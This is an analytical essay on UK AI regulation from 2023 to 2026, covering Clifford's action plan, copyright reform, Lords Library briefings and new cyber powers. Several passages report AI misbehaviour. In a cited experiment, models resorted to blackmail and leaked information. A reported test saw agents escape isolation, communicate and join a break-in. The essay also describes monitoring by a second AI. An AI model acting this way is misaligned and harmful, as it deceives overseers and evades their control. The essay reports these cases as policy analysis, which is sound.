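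Holmes reintroduced the bill on 4 March 2025. In *AI Regulations for the UK*, Whittaker found the text unchanged from November 2023. Labour had promised at second reading to "act decisively and not delay", but the bill made no progress under the new government. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2025) lists no stage after the first reading for the 2024–26 session.

Peers were still discussing the same problems in June 2026. Westminster Brief's *AI Regulation Bill* reports one peer's complaint that AI was keeping young people off job shortlists without their knowledge, and that they would have little redress if they found out. In the same debate Lord Harper, a Conservative, asked for "a relatively short piece of legislation" to give existing regulators a duty to adopt the principles (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Camrose had told the House more than two years earlier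 that the government expected to introduce a very similar duty.

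## Coverage of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the promised AI law

In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Within days of Labour's win, ministers asked the entrepreneur Matt Clifford to work out how the UK could benefit economically from AI, and his AI Opportunities Action Plan was ready about six months later. The government had still not introduced the binding rules when the House of Lords Library reviewed the subject at the end of 2025.

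### Clifford's fifty recommendations

Clifford's report came out on 13 January 2025 as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). It has three parts:

- Foundations (recommendations 1 to 30) covers computing power, data, skilled workers and regulation. Clifford wanted public computing capacity for AI research to grow at least twentyfold by 2030. He also proposed "AI Growth Zones", where data centres would get planning approval and electricity faster.
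- Adoption (31 to 49) concerns the use of AI in public services and business. Government should look for promising uses, test them in small pilots and expand the ones that work.
- Home-grown AI (50) is a single recommendation for a government unit that would work with private companies to secure the UK a stake in the most advanced systems.

Clifford called the plan an "asymmetric bet". If progress in AI slowed, the country would still benefit from today's systems and from its spending on infrastructure and training. If progress continued and the UK had no part in it, people elsewhere would make the important decisions. This is a reasonable argument for buying computers but a poorer guide to regulation, because the people harmed by a faulty system are often not the people who profit from it.

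In its response on the same day, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology agreed to 47 of the 50 recommendations. It partially agreed to two, on a licensable collection of British media and on visas for graduates of leading AI universities abroad. On the remaining recommendation, about copyright, it noted that it had launched a consultation. The law firm Wiggin's *AI Opportunities Action Plan is published* gives the same count and describes the government as endorsing the plan "wholeheartedly", but the detail of the response is much less enthusiastic about regulation.

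### New instructions for regulators

Clifford thought the "pro-innovation approach" Labour had inherited gave the UK an advantage over more regulated countries, and he wanted to keep it. But none of his eight recommendations on regulation, safety and assurance mentions the white paper's five principles. He was more interested in whether regulators were helping AI to spread. The table compares five of the eight recommendations with what the government committed to do. A sponsor department is the ministry responsible for a regulator.

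| Clifford's recommendation | The government's undertaking |
|---|---|
| 23. Continue to support and grow the AI Safety Institute | Confirm its funding in spending reviews, make it a statutory body and consult on a law for the most powerful models |
| 25. Commit to funding regulators so that they can build up AI expertise | Have each sponsor department work out with its regulator what expertise it will need |
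| 26. Put safe AI innovation into every sponsor department's strategic guidance to regulators | Do so where a department finds a problem and the law allows such guidance |
| 27. Work with regulators on sandboxes and similar schemes in priority sectors | Choose the sectors through the Regulatory Innovation Office and report by summer 2025 |
| 28. Require all regulators to report each year on how they have enabled AI innovation | Request reports from regulators with significant AI activities |

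The government marked all of these recommendations "Agree", but in its reply to recommendation 28 it replaced a requirement on all regulators with a request to some of them. In response to recommendation 25, it committed to finding out what was needed rather than to paying for it. Ministers had handled the 2023 principles similarly, asking regulators to act without imposing a duty.

Under the white paper, each regulator was to interpret fairness, transparency and the other principles for its own field. Under the plan, it would also account for its contribution to growth. Clifford suggested measuring this by, for example, how long the regulator took to publish guidance or decide on licences, and the resources it gave to AI work. The Equality and Human Rights Commission would do well on these measures if it quickly issued guidance on software that sorts job applicants, but none of them would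 give it credit for finding that such a product discriminated against women. Clifford also wrote that government must protect citizens from the most significant risks, with particular attention to marginalised groups, but he suggested no measure for that aim.

As a more radical fallback, Clifford suggested that ministers could empower a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" if regulators still lacked the incentive to promote innovation. This body could license pilots of AI products even where a sector's own rules forbade them, and it would take on liability for the risks. The Conservatives had refused to create a central regulator because it might conflict with the existing ones, whereas Clifford wanted a central body so that it could overrule them. The liability condition is valuable because the white paper had left open who would pay when an AI product caused harm. The government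 did not take up the idea in its response.

The government later returned to sandboxes. In June 2026 a minister told peers that a regulating for growth bill, announced in the King's Speech the month before, would create "cross-economy sandboxing powers" (the debate is on Parallel Parliament). This is much closer to Clifford's proposal than to the manifesto promise about powerful models.

Clifford said little about those models. He said it was essential "to act quickly to provide clarity" about how government would regulate them, and that any such regulation should above all preserve the capability, trust and collaboration built up by the AI Safety Institute, which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute a month later. These two aims conflict to some extent. The institute had gained early access to models through companies' cooperation, and a legal power to demand access might make them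 warier. But without such a power, a company could stop cooperating when a test was likely to go badly.

### Copyright

Clifford wanted the UK's copyright rules on text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large bodies of material, to be "at least as competitive as the EU". He thought the EU had found a way to support developers while letting rights holders control the use of their work, and that the uncertainty in the UK had "gone on too long".

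Ministers had already proposed a similar scheme in December 2024. Developers would be exempt from copyright law when training their models, and owners who objected would have to opt out. The House of Lords Library's *Copyright and artificial intelligence* (2025) followed on 27 January, two weeks after the action plan. Its summary explains the exemption and the opt-out but does not mention Clifford, the plan's author, or his recent call to reform the same law.

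Ministers formally abandoned the proposed exemption after intense scrutiny from the creative industries, the Law Gazette reported. The consultation had drawn 11,520 responses, according to the UK government's *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence*, published in March 2026. The House of Lords Library (2026) described the outcome in an article prepared for a debate on AI and society that June. The government no longer had a "preferred option" and would not change the law until it was confident that a reform would serve both the economy and citizens. In the meantime, it set up a taskforce on labelling AI content and a working group on small creative organisations, and promised a consultation on digital replicas of people. The uncertainty Clifford had complained of therefore remained fourteen months after he called for an urgent solution.

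### The Library and the action plan

The Library had few obvious occasions to explain the plan as a whole. Peers discussed it on 16 January 2025, when ministers repeated in the Lords a statement they had made in the Commons three days earlier (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The government also did not introduce an AI bill that would have prompted a briefing. The House of Lords Library's *Research Briefing* page lists fifteen bills that its staff explained between 20 March and 13 August 2025, and none was about AI. Lord Holmes's reintroduced bill did not have a second reading, so there was no debate on it to brief members for.

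The plan does appear in the article for Lord Fairfax of Cameron's debate of 8 January 2026 on keeping advanced AI under control. The House of Lords Library reported only one of the plan's fifty recommendations, the one on the AI Security Institute, and the government's agreement to it. That was a sensible choice for a debate about safety, but members did not learn from the article that the plan would also have regulators report on how they had promoted AI.

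The Library returned to the subject twice in June 2026. Its article on AI and society does not mention the plan and has no section on regulation. *AI regulation in the UK* was written for a question from Holmes about the case for a cross-sector bill. Other articles covered regulation as part of another topic. One on AI in the health service set out questions for regulators, and one on digital sovereignty discussed how far the UK should regulate technology companies based overseas.

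### The January 2026 account of UK regulation

Lord Fairfax's question arose from a warning that MI5's Sir Ken McCallum gave in October 2025 about autonomous AI systems that might escape human oversight. McCallum added that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios".

The Library distinguished two ways people could lose control of AI. They might gradually stop supervising it because its decisions were too fast or complex to follow, because they trusted it too much, or because competitors had already automated the same work. AI systems might also undermine supervision themselves, either because somebody designed them to or because their developers specified a goal badly and the system pursued something nobody intended. For the second possibility, the Library cited an experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, who gave AI models harmless business goals in a simulated company and found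 that some resorted to blackmail and leaked sensitive information.

According to the article, the UK "does not have any AI-specific regulation or legislation". The 2023 principles remain in place but still have no statutory force. The Library quoted the guidance to regulators that it is "vital to be able to intervene" in an AI system's operations, whatever its safety record. It did not mention the duty on regulators that Conservative ministers had expected to introduce, or their case for binding requirements on the most capable models, so a reader new to the subject could easily have thought those requirements were Labour's idea.

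The article also covers the international declarations that the UK signed at the 2023 and 2024 AI summits, and notes that the Labour government did not sign the 2025 Paris statement. It then explains the work of two teams at the AI Security Institute. One designs procedures for catching AI systems that try to evade control, such as having a second AI flag suspicious behaviour for people to check. The other funds research into giving AI systems the right goals in the first place.

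The article has no section on the EU, although the AI Act that James Tobin had described in draft was by then in force. A paragraph on the Act would have made the article more useful, because readers could have compared it with some of the measures that British campaigners wanted.

The Library gave outside critics much more space than Tobin had. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted compulsory testing of general-purpose models before release, reporting duties for developers, and powers for regulators to intervene when a model posed serious risks. ControlAI, a campaign group backed by more than 100 parliamentarians, wanted to ban the development of superintelligent AI, meaning AI that could outdo people at every mental task. RAND, a research organisation commissioned by the government, said that governments and developers first needed to agree on a definition of loss of control, and that ministers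 should consider making companies report incidents. The Centre for AI Safety proposed making cloud computing firms liable for escaped AI systems running on their machines, to give the firms a reason to look for such systems.

A peer could have built a speech on any of these specific proposals, but all four organisations start from the view that loss of control deserves serious preparation. The Library acknowledged disagreement about the risk and put one sceptical article in a footnote, yet it quoted nobody outside government who thought new law would be a mistake. This left members without defenders of the government's policy, whereas in 2023 they had lacked critics of it. In the debate, Fairfax feared that there might be only about five years left to act on superintelligence, while the next speaker, Lord Colgrain, began with the benefits that businesses were already getting from AI (Parallel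 Parliament, 2026).

### "Experts agree"

The article's most relevant statement on Fairfax's question is that "Experts agree that AI systems are currently not capable of undermining human control." The footnote cites the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 and its October update. Thirty countries commissioned the report, so it is decent evidence of a consensus, but it is a single source in two editions, both led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the later one was three months old by the day of the debate. The Library immediately qualified the claim by adding that, according to the same report, some systems had begun to show "rudimentary versions" of the relevant abilities, and that in December 2025 the AI Security Institute had found some of those abilities improving.

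The sentence seems fair as an account of expert opinion at the end of 2025, but it soon became dated. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported that OpenAI agents had got around their isolation during a test in July, communicated with one another and joined in breaking into another company's systems. An escape from one test is far from a lasting loss of human control, and it cannot show that the experts were wrong six months earlier. But it is hard to reconcile with a flat statement that AI systems cannot undermine human control, and anyone who read the article that autumn and missed the word "currently" would have been misled.

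### The law that kept moving

The Library was most useful on the promised legislation, where it listed the government's statements in chronological order. The King's Speech of July 2024 reaffirmed the manifesto promise. In January 2025 ministers said they would consult on a law. At the end of March, Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI, said the consultation would come "in due course". In June the *Guardian* reported that ministers had dropped a short bill planned for the current session and would bring a more comprehensive one in the next. By December the Secretary of State, Liz Kendall, no longer favoured "a big all-encompassing bill" and was considering whether particular problems needed action.

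Within about six months, the plan had grown from a short bill to a comprehensive one and then shrunk again, and no text had appeared. The Library did not mention that the government, in its response to Clifford, had given spring 2025 as the timeline for the recommendation under which it promised to consult. Including this would have made the delay clearer.

Exchanges in the Lords add detail missing from the briefings. In April 2025 Lord Vallance of Balham, by then a science minister, said that the government "remain committed to bringing forward AI legislation" and was still refining its proposals (Parallel Parliament, 2025). As Sir Patrick Vallance, he had written the review that the Conservatives cited against regulating too soon. In July Holmes asked for the date of the consultation (Parallel Parliament, 2025), and in November a minister answering him could not "confirm the timing of any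 such Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). Ministers had gone from committing to bring forward a law to refusing to speculate about one. Holmes raised the matter again in a June 2026 debate, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, and called the policy "wait-and-see, voluntary, partial, piecemeal".

### New powers through a cyber security bill

The government changed its tone in the autumn of 2026. On 12 October the minister for AI told the Commons that the country must prepare for serious incidents in which AI agents went beyond their instructions, and that "we cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, and said the government would consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already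 before Parliament, could better protect essential services.

A week later ministers tabled an amendment to that bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to help the government find out how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Ministers would set the details later through secondary legislation, after consulting industry. Smith (2026), in the UnHerd comment piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the amendment as going much further, granting very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

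Both descriptions could be accurate. An official who wants to know why an American company's agent attacked a British hospital will need access to the company, and a power broad enough to allow that investigation could also allow many others. How far ministers could go would depend largely on the secondary legislation, so peers have good reason to examine the clause closely while they can still amend it.

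An amendment of this kind fits Kendall's preference for acting in specific areas. It is also narrower than Labour's manifesto promise, since it deals with cyber security and would not help a job applicant whom a biased system had ranked low. Enforcement abroad would also be difficult. However, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta all have significant AI offices in London, according to Clifford's plan, and British inspectors could at least visit those.
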